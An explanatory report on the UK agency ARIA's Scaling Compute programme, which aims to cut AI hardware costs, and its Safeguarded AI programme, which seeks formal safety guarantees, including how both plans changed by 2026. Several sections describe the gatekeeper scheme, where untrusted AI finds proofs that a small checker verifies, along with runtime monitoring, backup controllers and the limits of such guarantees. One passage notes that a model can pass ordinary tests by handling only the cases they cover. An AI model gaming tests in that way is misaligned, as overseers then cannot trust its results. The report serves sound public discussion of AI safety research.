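# ARIA's Scaling Compute and Safeguarded AI programmes: cheaper AI hardware and provable safety at one agency

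## How one agency came to fund both programmes, 2022 to early 2024

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk scientific research. Parliament created it in 2022, partly on the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. In spring 2024 ARIA opened two programmes on artificial intelligence within about a month of each other. Scaling Compute aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of 1,000 or more. Safeguarded AI set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. As far as the public record shows, nobody at ARIA planned them as a pair, and the agency came to fund both mostly because of how it works.

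Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples in the data. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. Developers pay for training mostly before they release a model, while inference costs grow with every use.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, with a computer checking the proof. Testing a program that sorts lists shows that it works on the lists somebody tried, while a formal proof covers every possible list. The proof doesn't catch errors in the specification, though. If the specification doesn't require the output to keep all the original items, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

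### A funder with few instructions

ARIA goes back to the March 2020 Budget, which confirmed £800 million for a new research funder. Dominic Cummings, a former Downing Street adviser, was reportedly a driving force behind it, according to PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to 'redefine' computing*. In the UK government's 2021 policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, ministers said they would not choose the agency's research topics. They expected that most of its programmes might fail, and hoped that the few successes would make up for the failures.

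The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2022). It lets ARIA conduct or fund research in any of the sciences, including the social sciences, in Britain or abroad. ARIA can use grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies. It must have regard to the benefit of the United Kingdom, but economic growth, scientific innovation and quality of life all count as benefits, so this rules out very little. A section on "tolerance to failure" lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits and "carries a high risk of failure". The government cannot dissolve the agency before February 2032, ten years after the Act passed.

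The Secretary of State kept the power to give ARIA binding directions on national security grounds. Otherwise, the UK government and the devolved administrations promised in the *ARIA independence agreement* not to direct the agency's funding through legislation or other means.

Unlike DARPA, whose programmes serve the US Department of Defense, ARIA has no common customer for its programmes. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, described this as an advantage to MPs on 3 September 2025, saying that the broad mandate had helped ARIA attract talented people (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The broad mandate also meant that ARIA's founding documents did not require it to work on AI or specify how to balance one kind of AI research against another.

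ARIA became a legal entity on 25 January 2023. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024), its initial allocation was about £800 million over five years to 2025/26, and by the end of March 2024 it had spent £8.6 million, mostly on setting itself up. In the same report its chair, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, wrote that if ARIA stayed true to its mission, "only a fraction of our programmes will succeed". By that standard, it would be normal for Scaling Compute, Safeguarded AI or both to fail.

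### How a programme comes about

ARIA says its method is to "back people, then projects". It first hires a Programme Director, a scientist or engineer on a limited term, and then bases the programme on what that person thinks is worth doing. The UK government had illustrated the idea with an imaginary industrial engineer who wants to build a flying personal transport device. She gets £50,000 to develop a proposal over three months. If it succeeds, she gets a job and £20 million over five years. She then needs only two approvals for each decision, and can start and stop projects as evidence comes in.

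ARIA opened its first call for directors in February 2023, and eight directors started that October. Each director, or pair of directors, then described an opportunity space, ARIA's name for a broad area where it thinks breakthroughs are possible and too few people are looking. There were seven spaces by February 2024. Directors could use small "seed" grants to try out ideas within a space before committing to a programme. In Bramhavar's area these grants went up to £500,000 each, and ARIA's *A dive into science entrepreneurship*, a newsletter from spring 2024, invited proposals that contradicted the agency's stated beliefs as well as ones that agreed with them.

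The director next writes a programme thesis arguing for a particular programme, which ARIA publishes with an online feedback form. The director then asks internally for a budget and authority to launch, and the chief executive decides. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis Nora Ammann wrote after taking over that programme in 2026, sets out ARIA's general criteria for the capability a programme seeks. The capability should change people's sense of what is possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to come about without ARIA. These criteria apply to each programme on its own, so a proposal could meet them all regardless of its effect on ARIA's other programmes.

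Once a programme is approved, ARIA invites applications. Applicants to Scaling Compute could send a short concept paper by 27 March 2024, hear whether a full proposal would be competitive, and submit that proposal by 7 May. The programme's director picks the projects and monitors them. ARIA's standard grant terms, in a version issued that October (ARIA, 2024), provide for quarterly reviews. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in these reviews the director asks whether each project is still on track to contribute to the programme and whether the team is working with the intensity ARIA expects. If not, there is "a hard conversation". Gur gave the example of Scaling Compute's director, Suraj Bramhavar, who decided within six months that two projects were not what he had thought, and ARIA moved to shut them down.

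A programme director has a great deal of control within their programme. The chief executive and the board, who choose the directors and approve the budgets, are responsible for how the programmes relate to each other. The UK government had left it to ARIA's leadership to balance breadth and depth across the portfolio, so any plan for ARIA's AI work as a whole would have come from them.

### Two directors, two theses

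Bramhavar is an electrical engineer who had worked at Intel on silicon photonics, the use of light to carry data on and between chips. He helped turn it from a research effort into a business worth more than $1 billion. He then co-founded Sync Computing, which grew out of his research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and helps customers use cloud computing more efficiently. His opportunity space at ARIA, Nature Computes Better, started from the premise that brains and other natural systems process information with far less energy than today's computers.

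David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", had been a senior software engineer at Twitter, co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and led an international neuroscience collaboration. Immediately before joining ARIA, he was a research fellow in technical AI safety at Oxford. His opportunity space was Mathematics for Safe AI.

Bramhavar and Davidad also arrived at their programmes by different routes. ARIA (2026) later said that Scaling Compute began with a broad question about whether radically different hardware could make large-scale AI much cheaper. While exploring the field, Bramhavar found a neglected area between computing and physics that was hard to support through existing funders and commercial models. Davidad started with a more developed idea. By the time his programme launched, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee reliable AI, according to ARIA's *Backed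 by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. If ARIA had chosen different candidates in 2023, it could easily have ended up with only one of these programmes, or with neither.

ARIA dates its first programme thesis to December 2023 but does not name the programme. The thesis was probably Bramhavar's for Scaling Compute, since that was the first programme to open for applications and davidad's original thesis appeared in early 2024. Scaling Compute launched in March 2024 with £42 million. The Next Web's *UK looks to nature to train AI at 0.1% of the cost* (2024) reported the launch on 13 March, and Data Center Dynamics' *UK's ARIA seeks ideas to cut AI compute costs* gave the programme's length as four years.

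Safeguarded AI followed in April with £59 million, also over four years. The April date is based on the programme's first funding call, which ran from 11 April to 28 May 2024 according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, a listing for applicants. The launch announcement on ARIA's website, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), is dated 12 November 2024 but describes that call as newly open. The call was small, offering up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards on the underlying theory. Together the two launch budgets came to £101 million, about an eighth of ARIA's initial allocation.

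Neither ARIA's 2023/24 annual report nor its 2025 corporate plan, *Building for breakthroughs*, sets out a plan for AI that connects the two programmes. The annual report introduces Bramhavar and davidad among the other directors, each with a separate subject. The corporate plan puts the programmes in separate opportunity spaces, and neither entry refers to the other. A lack of interest in AI at the top of the agency is unlikely to be the reason, since Clifford has advised two governments on the subject and ARIA's outside advisers included Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind.

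The closest thing to a common purpose is Gur's description of both programmes as steps towards safe and transformative AI. He told the Financial Times, in a remark reprinted by The Next Web, that Scaling Compute could help to "pave the way for globally accessible, safe, and transformative AI". At the launch of Safeguarded AI, he spoke of "a viable and scalable path to safe and transformative AI". That is a fair description of the goal of Safeguarded AI, davidad's programme. Gur's remark about Scaling Compute, Bramhavar's programme, did not include the argument needed to connect it to safety.

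### Ethics, one programme at a time

ARIA's risk appetite statement mainly covers risks to the agency itself or in the course of its work. ARIA accepts a high risk that programmes will fail, a medium risk to its reputation, and a low risk in matters such as security, fraud, legal compliance and environmental damage. The risk that a technology will work and then cause harm when other people use it does not fit well on that scale. ARIA handles that risk through a separate ethics process.

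Allison Gardner, an MP, asked Gur at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee whether anyone could stop a project on ethical grounds. Gur replied that, before seeking approval, directors must engage with the social and ethical questions their programme raises. They also publish the thesis and invite comments on its non-technical aspects. Any further requirements depend on the programme. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, but Gur said the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret".

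Exploring Climate Cooling, which studies whether people could deliberately cool the planet, needed the most oversight. Gur said ARIA treated it differently because the field is full of misinformation and the world has not yet settled how to govern such research. ARIA set up an oversight committee of outside international experts, who reviewed every proposal the agency was inclined to fund and made recommendations to Gur, who made the decision. Committee members can see all the information about the projects and may voice concerns in public at any time without asking permission.

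They cannot stop the work, and Gur defended this as deliberate. He argued that a committee with a veto would be cautious and settle on whatever all its members could accept, so ARIA would lose the unusual projects it exists to fund. Gardner replied that people in AI ethics believe there should be a "go, no-go" decision point, but she accepted that Gur had explained why ARIA lacks one, and moved on. His argument is somewhat persuasive for a funder of long shots. But the arrangement leaves the final say with the person whose job is to get ambitious programmes launched, and the main check on that person is the threat of bad publicity.

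Neither AI programme appears to have a comparable committee. When ARIA described its extra oversight arrangements in 2025, it named only the climate cooling programme. Safeguarded AI does fund work on ethics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six teams, with backgrounds from law and economics to philosophy, who study how the programme's technical methods could fit with social values and effective governance. But funding research on governance is different from letting outsiders inspect the programme and criticise it in public. Gur's second reason for the climate committee, that the world has yet to agree on the rules, seems to apply to advanced AI too.

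ARIA's board has an Ethics and Social Responsibility Committee that covers every programme. ARIA established it in March 2024, the month Scaling Compute launched, and it had not met by the end of that month. Under ARIA's risk framework, the committee reviews ethical risks three times a year, but it met only once in the following twelve months, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025). ARIA recruited its first external ethics advisers during the same year. Internal auditors also examined how ARIA approves programmes and gave the process their top rating, but they checked governance and controls, so the rating doesn't show that ARIA considered every relevant question.

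Much of the system that Gur described in 2025 was therefore new or missing when ARIA launched its two AI programmes. Even the finished system handles one programme at a time. Bramhavar had to consider the ethics of cheaper hardware, and davidad the ethics of AI with safety guarantees. Neither was responsible for considering how cheaper hardware would affect the problem davidad was trying to solve, and there is no public evidence that the board committee considered it.

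## The two plans of 2024: training AI at a thousandth of the cost, and AI with mathematical guarantees

Both directors set out their plans in writing, so anyone can check how far each had thought about the other's subject. The plans differ in kind more than one might expect from programmes with the same funder. Bramhavar wanted to change the physics inside the chip, while Davidad wanted to change what an AI developer has to show before switching a system on.

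### Borrowing from nature

In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, Bramhavar (2023) argued that digital chips had improved steadily for more than fifty years, but that the usual ways of improving them now cost too much to be worth it. Physics still allows large gains in efficiency, though. In *Nature computes better* (2023), which describes the opportunity space, Bramhavar estimated that a chip needs about 1,000 times the theoretical minimum energy to flip one bit (a single 1 or 0). Sending that bit across the chip takes 10,000 times more energy than flipping it.

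Bramhavar identified three ways natural systems such as brains differ from computers. Natural systems don't keep memory separate from computation, whereas a computer constantly moves numbers between the two. They work despite noise and use more values than 0 and 1, whereas a digital circuit uses energy to keep its signals clean. They also have no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of a chip in step. The field of neuromorphic computing, which copies features of the brain in hardware, had mostly focused on merging memory with computation, but Bramhavar wanted to use all three properties at once.

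AI was a good place to try this because it tolerates some error and relies on a few operations repeated enormously often. Bramhavar named matrix multiplication, matrix inversion and Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity by drawing many random examples. (A matrix is a grid of numbers. Neural networks store what they have learned in very large ones.)

The first version of the thesis, published in November 2023, left open which AI workload to target. After consulting outside experts, Bramhavar chose training. He found that nearly all research on AI hardware was about inference, while what AI can do depends on how well people can train it. That is a reasonable argument for a funder looking for neglected work, but training is also the harder problem. It changes a network's stored numbers at every step, often by tiny amounts, while inference leaves them alone. The programme has since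 moved towards inference.

By October 2024, ARIA aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large models by a factor of more than 1,000 (*A deep dive on Scaling Compute*, 2024). It put the cost of training the largest models at over £100 million. If all of that were hardware, a thousandfold cut would bring £100 million down to £100,000. Bramhavar was less sure of the figure than the programme's title suggests. His open questions included whether ARIA had accurate costs at industrial scale, and whether the target was far enough ahead of where industry would be in three to five years anyway.

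### Multiplying with resistors

A digital circuit needs a network of transistors to add two numbers. But when two wires carrying current join, the current in the joined wire is already the sum, by Kirchhoff's current law. A resistor can multiply, because by Ohm's law the current through it equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which measures how easily it lets current through. A grid of resistors uses both laws to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers.

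In the example below, two input wires carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and a resistor connects each input wire to each output wire. The output wires are at zero volts. The resistors' conductances, in millisiemens (mS), are the entries of the matrix.

| | Input at 0.2 V | Input at 0.1 V | Current out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wire 1 | 1 mS | 2 mS | 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 mA |
| Output wire 2 | 3 mS | 1 mS | 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 mA |

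The answer, 0.4 and 0.7 milliamps, appears almost as soon as the voltages do. The circuit has done four multiplications and two additions without logic gates or a clock. The resistors store the matrix, so the circuit doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory.

The trouble is precision. Suppose the output currents run from 0 to 1 milliamp and the chip has to read them to 8 bits, the number format Bramhavar assumed for his target. It must distinguish 256 levels about 0.004 milliamps apart. A 1 per cent error in the 3 mS resistor shifts the current on output wire 2 by 0.006 milliamps, enough to make the reading wrong. Engineers can use better components, repeat the measurement or build finer converters, but all of these add expense or use more energy, which reduces the gain.

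Bramhavar answered that AI may not need high precision, as designers of digital chips had recently shown. The 4-bit chip he cited was built for inference, and so was one of the two analogue designs he cited for efficiency gains above 1,000-fold. The evidence was decent for the programme as he first sketched it, but weaker once he chose to focus on training.

The energy used to move data can limit the gain from more efficient multiplication. If multiplication uses 90 per cent of a system's energy and moving data uses the other 10 per cent, eliminating the energy used for multiplication would give only a tenfold improvement. To reach a thousandfold improvement, engineers would have to cut the system's total energy use, including data movement, to 0.1 per cent of the original.

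Bramhavar saw this problem and wanted technologies that either also cut the cost of moving data or work at a scale large enough to spread that cost over many more calculations. Scale helps a lot. The small grid above does four multiplications for two numbers in and two out, while a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 does a million for a thousand in and a thousand out. But ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) warns that an improvement in one component may disappear when engineers assess the whole rack.

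### The 12 projects

The thesis had proposed two kinds of award, one for integrated systems that outsiders could test against a specification and one for radical early-stage ideas. ARIA had instead sorted the 12 projects by subject by the time it announced them. Two build software simulators to let researchers estimate a design's speed, power use and cost before anyone makes it. Two work on moving data. One, at the chip company Alphawave Semi, aims to use electronics and light to carry more than 10 terabits per second through each millimetre of connection.

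The other eight try new ways of doing the basic operations. The start-up Fractile is the closest to the resistor example, developing analogue grids that multiply matrices inside memory. Its award was £5 million, according to Data Phoenix's *Fractile received a 5m award from the UK's Advanced Research Invention Agency*. A team at Cornell University is looking for training algorithms that work despite the imprecision of analogue hardware.

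Normal Computing has a stranger project, which uses the noise in networks of coupled oscillators to invert matrices. The simplest case is one spring shaken by random heat. If the spring is twice as stiff, its average squared distance from rest is half as large. That average is proportional to one divided by the stiffness, so measuring it amounts to doing a division. When many springs are coupled together, the same physics gives the inverse of a whole matrix, which can be read from how the springs move relative to each other. The measurements have to run long enough to give a good average.

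ARIA kept to CMOS, the standard process for making chips, so that successful designs would have a clear route to mass production. It passed over proposals for new memory materials and for computing with light, though Bramhavar's thesis had listed both as interesting. This was sensible for a four-year programme, but it ruled out one way to reach the target, because the other design he had cited for a gain above 1,000-fold was optical.

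### From testing to proof

Davidad complained that AI safety tests only cover what the testers think of. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) he gave the example of Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, who beat programs considered stronger than the one that had defeated a former world champion. Pelrine had learned that such programs fail to detect when a ring of their own stones is about to be captured. Ordinary games would not have exposed this flaw, however many the programs won. Yet fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

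Davidad's alternative appeared in the original Safeguarded AI thesis in early 2024 and, that May, in a more general form in Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper has 17 authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nora Ammann, who would later take over the programme. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
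- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

The specification needs the world model because most things people care about happen outside the computer. A program's output can be checked against a requirement like "no blackouts" only after someone has described how that output affects the grid.

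The gatekeeper combines these. Human experts and AI assistants write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Developers then retrain a frontier model, one of the most capable available, to control a particular system. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller is safe. Developers can deploy the controller only after a small, formally verified program has checked the proof.

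What I find clever about this sort of scheme is usually what its critics find suspicious: it lets untrusted AI do the hard part.

Finding a proof can take enormous ingenuity, but checking one is routine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof. Nobody needs to understand the proof or the AI that found it.

### A guarantee for a power grid

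Davidad's example of a guarantee compares the AI with doing nothing. In words, it reads:

> The probability that someone comes to harm with the AI in control, who would not have come to harm if the AI had done nothing, is below 0.0001.

He suggested balancing a power grid as one use. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and the unknowns include the weather, what people switch on and which equipment fails. A scenario is one complete set of these unknowns. For each scenario, the world model predicts what happens with and without the AI. If people come to harm under the AI in 300 out of a million equally likely scenarios, but in 250 of those the same people would have come to harm anyway, the remaining 50 count against the AI. That is a probability of 0.00005, half the limit, so the AI passes.

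The formula is strict in that a scenario counts as a failure if the AI harms one person who would otherwise have been fine, even if it saves a thousand others. But it could be very lax, depending on what "doing nothing" means. If it means leaving the grid with no controller, the grid would soon collapse and almost anyone the AI could harm would come to harm anyway, so even a bad AI might pass. The test would be much harder to pass if "doing nothing" meant leaving the existing human operators in charge.

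Counting scenarios is still only testing in a simulation, though, whereas a proof has to cover every case the model allows. Suppose that in the world model, demand can never rise more than 300 megawatts above supply within a minute. The gatekeeper approves an action only if, for any surge up to that size, the grid would end the minute in balance and with enough reserve to absorb another such surge. If no action qualifies, a simple backup controller takes over, and the previous minute's check has already shown that it can keep the grid safe. A grid that starts in balance is therefore in balance after one minute, after two, and so on indefinitely. The proof covers every pattern of demand within the limit, including patterns nobody thought to simulate.

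### Three parts and their budgets

Davidad divided the programme into three parts, each meant to answer a claim he expected sceptics to make. For the tooling part, the claim was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. This part would produce a language for world models and specifications, a proof checker, and software that people without mathematical training could use. ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software, in addition to the £3.5 million for theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

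The machine-learning part was meant to counter the claim that AI with guarantees could never compete with ordinary AI. ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for all of it, to one non-profit organisation. The applications part was meant to show that someone would use the result. Innovate UK Business Connect reported £5.4 million for its first phase and £8.4 million planned for a second. These calls add up to £49.5 million of the programme's £59 million.

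Davidad wanted the tooling developed openly and the machine learning in secret, with strict confidentiality agreements and protection against leaks. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for people with bad specifications. He wrote that success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents.

The programme also loosened its standard of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numbers, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for humans to read. They set the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8, where one can stop checking at any time and know how much remains unchecked. A later revision of the programme thesis accepted level 7. Level 7 methods start with the areas where problems are likely and would cover every case if run forever, but they give no figure for what they have missed so far.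 The programme could therefore have met its own standard without producing what its director's paper calls a strong guarantee.

### A proof about the model

The main objection is that the proof covers only the model, not the real world. If demand on the real grid jumps by 500 megawatts in a minute, a proof about 300-megawatt surges is still correct, but it doesn't prevent a blackout.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the proposals for biology required something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that verifies whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture, which requires a model of what the resulting molecules could do to people. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to write formally verified software, but did not think it could replace other work on AI safety.

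Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula shows how demanding the method is. If the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the guarantee holds for a day with a probability of at least about 99.9 per cent, but for a year that lower bound falls to 59 per cent. To keep a year's risk from model error below davidad's limit of 0.0001, the chance of error would have to be under about two in ten billion per minute, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a real grid.

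They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be living in a world that can be modelled accurately. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong, using a model that humans can audit. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and probably the best reason to build one, but it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate.

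In practice, the approach would involve monitoring the system as it runs, switching to a backup if the world stops matching the model, and approving the AI for limited periods. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the world matches the model, and monitoring checks whether it does. Agustín Martinez Suñe, answering another critic online, also stressed that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Still, "guaranteed safe" is an unfortunate name if the defence is that the guarantee is conditional and probabilistic.

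The objection is a bigger problem for the paper than for the programme. Davidad asked for applications where scientists already understood the system and small errors would not swamp the predictions. Power grids fit that description much better than human bodies do. But he also hoped that the same methods would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AI, which would require some of the hardest modelling there is.

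### Risk in one thesis, hardware in the other

Neither Bramhavar's thesis nor *Nature computes better* discusses AI risk. Bramhavar came closest when he observed that access to computing technology, and its governance, had become a major geopolitical issue. He also noted that few firms could still afford to work at the leading edge. ARIA listed "who can build AI" among the things that high training costs affect. On this view, the problem is that too few people have access to powerful computing.

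Davidad wrote a great deal about risk but didn't discuss what would happen if hardware became much cheaper. He assumed that frontier models would already exist, since the gatekeeper starts from one. An appendix to the revised thesis treats the race to build powerful AI as a two-player game. Each player can take the mainstream route, which is more profitable but more likely to end in an accident, or use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees.

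Whether they cooperate depends on how long the safe route takes and how much money it makes in the meantime. Davidad estimated that it was perceived as taking 30 years of research and yielding 3 per cent of unconstrained AI's economic value, which gave neither player a reason to cooperate. He hoped that a successful programme would change these figures to 13 years and 6 per cent. It would then be rational for each player to take the safe route, provided the other did too.

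Two players is the simplest case, and davidad presented it that way, but it is still a substantial assumption because two developers can watch each other and strike a deal much more easily than twenty can. His plans for the machine-learning part similarly had one secure British organisation holding the methods and a board deciding what to release.

The two plans have some technical overlap, although neither director mentions it. Bramhavar wanted hardware for Monte Carlo sampling and probabilistic programming, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose using both techniques to build world models. Bengio, a co-author of their paper, also co-developed one of the training algorithms that Bramhavar cited as alternatives to the standard method.

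Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to Bramhavar's subject when they discuss controlling hardware. They suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, and a verified system that would run data centres and enforce legal caps on compute. They do not discuss how effective such a cap would be if the same amount of training cost a thousandth as much.

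## How fast AI progress changed both programmes, 2025 to December 2026

Both programmes had to change their plans soon after ARIA funded their first teams. Bramhavar had designed Scaling Compute around the cost of training a model, but developers then found that they could also improve a model's answers by letting it run for longer. For Safeguarded AI, Davidad had planned to pay a team to teach AI the skills that his proofs required, but frontier models soon began to learn those skills anyway.

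### A moving target

ARIA's move to close two of the 12 hardware projects probably came in the first half of 2025, since Bramhavar still counted 12 teams that February.

The bigger change also began in February. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted that he had failed to predict how training would develop. He had aimed at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He now also saw value in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further examples, and in "repetitive inference", in which a model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, as OpenAI's new models did. The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile shown how much clever software could save in pre-training, although Bramhavar thought the press had misreported the size of the savings.

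He asked his teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as how many operations per second a chip performs per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, reasoning that technical measures always leave something out and that cost most influences whether anyone adopts a technology.

A cost target is measured against a baseline, which falls as commercial hardware gets cheaper. If the price of doing the same work halved every year, a chip 1,000 times cheaper than the hardware of 2024 would be only 125 times cheaper than the hardware of 2027. ARIA therefore decided to hire a team to measure what a few leading models cost to run on the latest commercial hardware. The team would publish quarterly reports from May 2025 until the programme ended in autumn 2027.

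### From new chips to whole racks

In February 2026 ARIA announced £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, more than the whole programme's launch budget. Bramhavar had passed over inference when he wrote his thesis because so many other people were working on it.

ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* says that start-ups with a promising chip have nowhere to show it working in a full system because large, closed systems dominate the market. CommonAI, a British community interest company, runs the Scaling Inference Lab for ARIA and plans to build a new rack, or cabinet of connected servers, every six months. Each rack includes one unproven technology, and outside users can run AI models on the rack. ARIA pays for integration and testing, while the partner companies contribute matching money or technical work.

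Bramhavar believes most of the industry is pursuing peak performance with tightly integrated systems of near-identical chips. He thinks costs would fall much faster with low-power chips, new networking and software, and open interfaces that let different companies' parts work together.

The Lab calls each of its test systems a cluster. In Cluster 1, engineers try to get useful performance from cheap and older graphics chips through pipeline parallelism. They split a model's layers among several chips, and each chip does its share and passes the result to the next. Little data passes between the chips, so cheap connections are enough. If there are four chips and each takes 10 milliseconds, the system can produce a word every 10 milliseconds by serving four users in turn. The drawback is that each user still waits 40 milliseconds for each new word, because the work has to pass through all four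 slow chips.

Cluster 2 combines different kinds of AI chip and gives each the work that suits it. For example, reading a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the reply depends more on how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory. Callosum, one of the Lab's partners, makes software that divides work in this way.

Cluster 3 tests optical circuit switching. An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads where the data should go, and turns the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch steers the light directly. This saves time and energy, but the switch has to set up the path before the data arrives. Another partner, Oriole Networks, is building a cluster around its own optical network.

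As ARIA describes them, none of these clusters tests the kind of chip the programme started with, which computes with grids of resistors or with noise. A lab has to begin with hardware that exists, and many gains disappear at the level of the rack. Still, the money has moved a long way from new physics. Two consecutive editions of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), a quarterly register of contracts and payments, list £11.1 million in payments to CommonAI in the first half of 2026. Fractile, which is developing the analogue resistor grids, received £2.6 million over the same period.

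In June 2026 the UK government committed at least £20 million more to expand the Lab, as part of its AI Hardware Plan. The Lab has also partnered with a £100 million scheme that buys research and development to make AI infrastructure more efficient.

ARIA does not appear to have published any measured result against the thousandfold target. Its September 2026 account of the programme explains what the clusters are testing, but gives no figure for how much any technology has cut costs. The account also describes the 2024 target as cutting the cost of "running large-scale AI", when the target at the time was to cut the cost of training it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the programme is to its goal, or exactly which cost it now hopes to cut.

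Bramhavar's term is nearly over. To provide continuity, ARIA has advertised for a director for the Lab and a Programme Director to develop new programmes in the same opportunity space, now called Nature-Inspired Computation. It has not said who will get either job. Neither job description mentions the original chip projects, so it is unclear who will manage them until they finish.

### The competition ARIA stopped

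For most of 2025, Safeguarded AI went roughly to plan. Nine teams had started on the applications part by April, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That summer ARIA signed contracts with software companies, including Obsidian Systems (£4.0 million) and Ink & Switch (£3.2 million). ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists these contracts under the programme. For the machine-learning part, ARIA had offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared bids for the single £18 million grant.

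ARIA then cancelled the competition shortly before the final bids were due. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, davidad explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop would soon "come online" by default.

Davidad had not realised that he could stop so late. He mentioned to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably reject every bid. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad quickly agreed, and so did Gur when they called him.

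This was a good use of ARIA's freedom to change its mind, and later events have mostly supported davidad's view. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

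But besides developing skill at proofs, the grant was meant to keep the methods, which davidad thought people could misuse, inside one secure non-profit organisation. After the cancellation, those methods were more likely to come from AI companies. Davidad even hoped that the companies would train their models on ARIA's open-source tools. He argued that a proof checker gives better feedback than ordinary tests, which a model can pass by handling only the cases they cover.

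### Giving up on the gatekeeper

Early in 2026 ARIA also shifted the applications part to cybersecurity. It dropped the planned second phase, which would have applied the tools to physical systems such as power grids. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them.

ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than the agency had projected, disproving its hypothesis that developers might withhold from general release dangerous dual-use models, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. ARIA had originally planned to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI, through a gatekeeper instead of a chat service that answers almost anything. That would have reduced the danger most if companies had kept their riskiest models behind the gatekeeper. Once similar models are on general release, someone with bad intentions can use one of those instead.

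In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann goes further and writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She moved the £18 million into tooling, which by then had no money left to award. The programme still aims to produce proofs about AI-written code and AI controllers, but it has stopped trying to make a gatekeeper the normal way to deploy powerful AI. The gatekeeper was the part of the 2024 plan that addressed the most serious risks, and the new thesis replaces it with a more achievable goal.

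Ammann took over as Programme Director between the November interview and the new thesis, but ARIA's announcement of the change is undated. Davidad became a technical adviser. ARIA said Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him. It has not announced another change of director since.

ARIA later moved the programme from the Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space to Trust Everything, Everywhere, which also includes a programme called Scaling Trust. The two programmes were due to share a £10 million funding call. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists seven of the 22 original theory projects as closed and the other 15 as active.

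### How a fleet of agents would prove things

As with the gatekeeper, untrusted AI finds the proofs and a small program checks them, but the number of AI agents working at once is new. Existing proof software was made for people editing text files. Ammann wants something closer to a shared database that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects that agents can search and combine.

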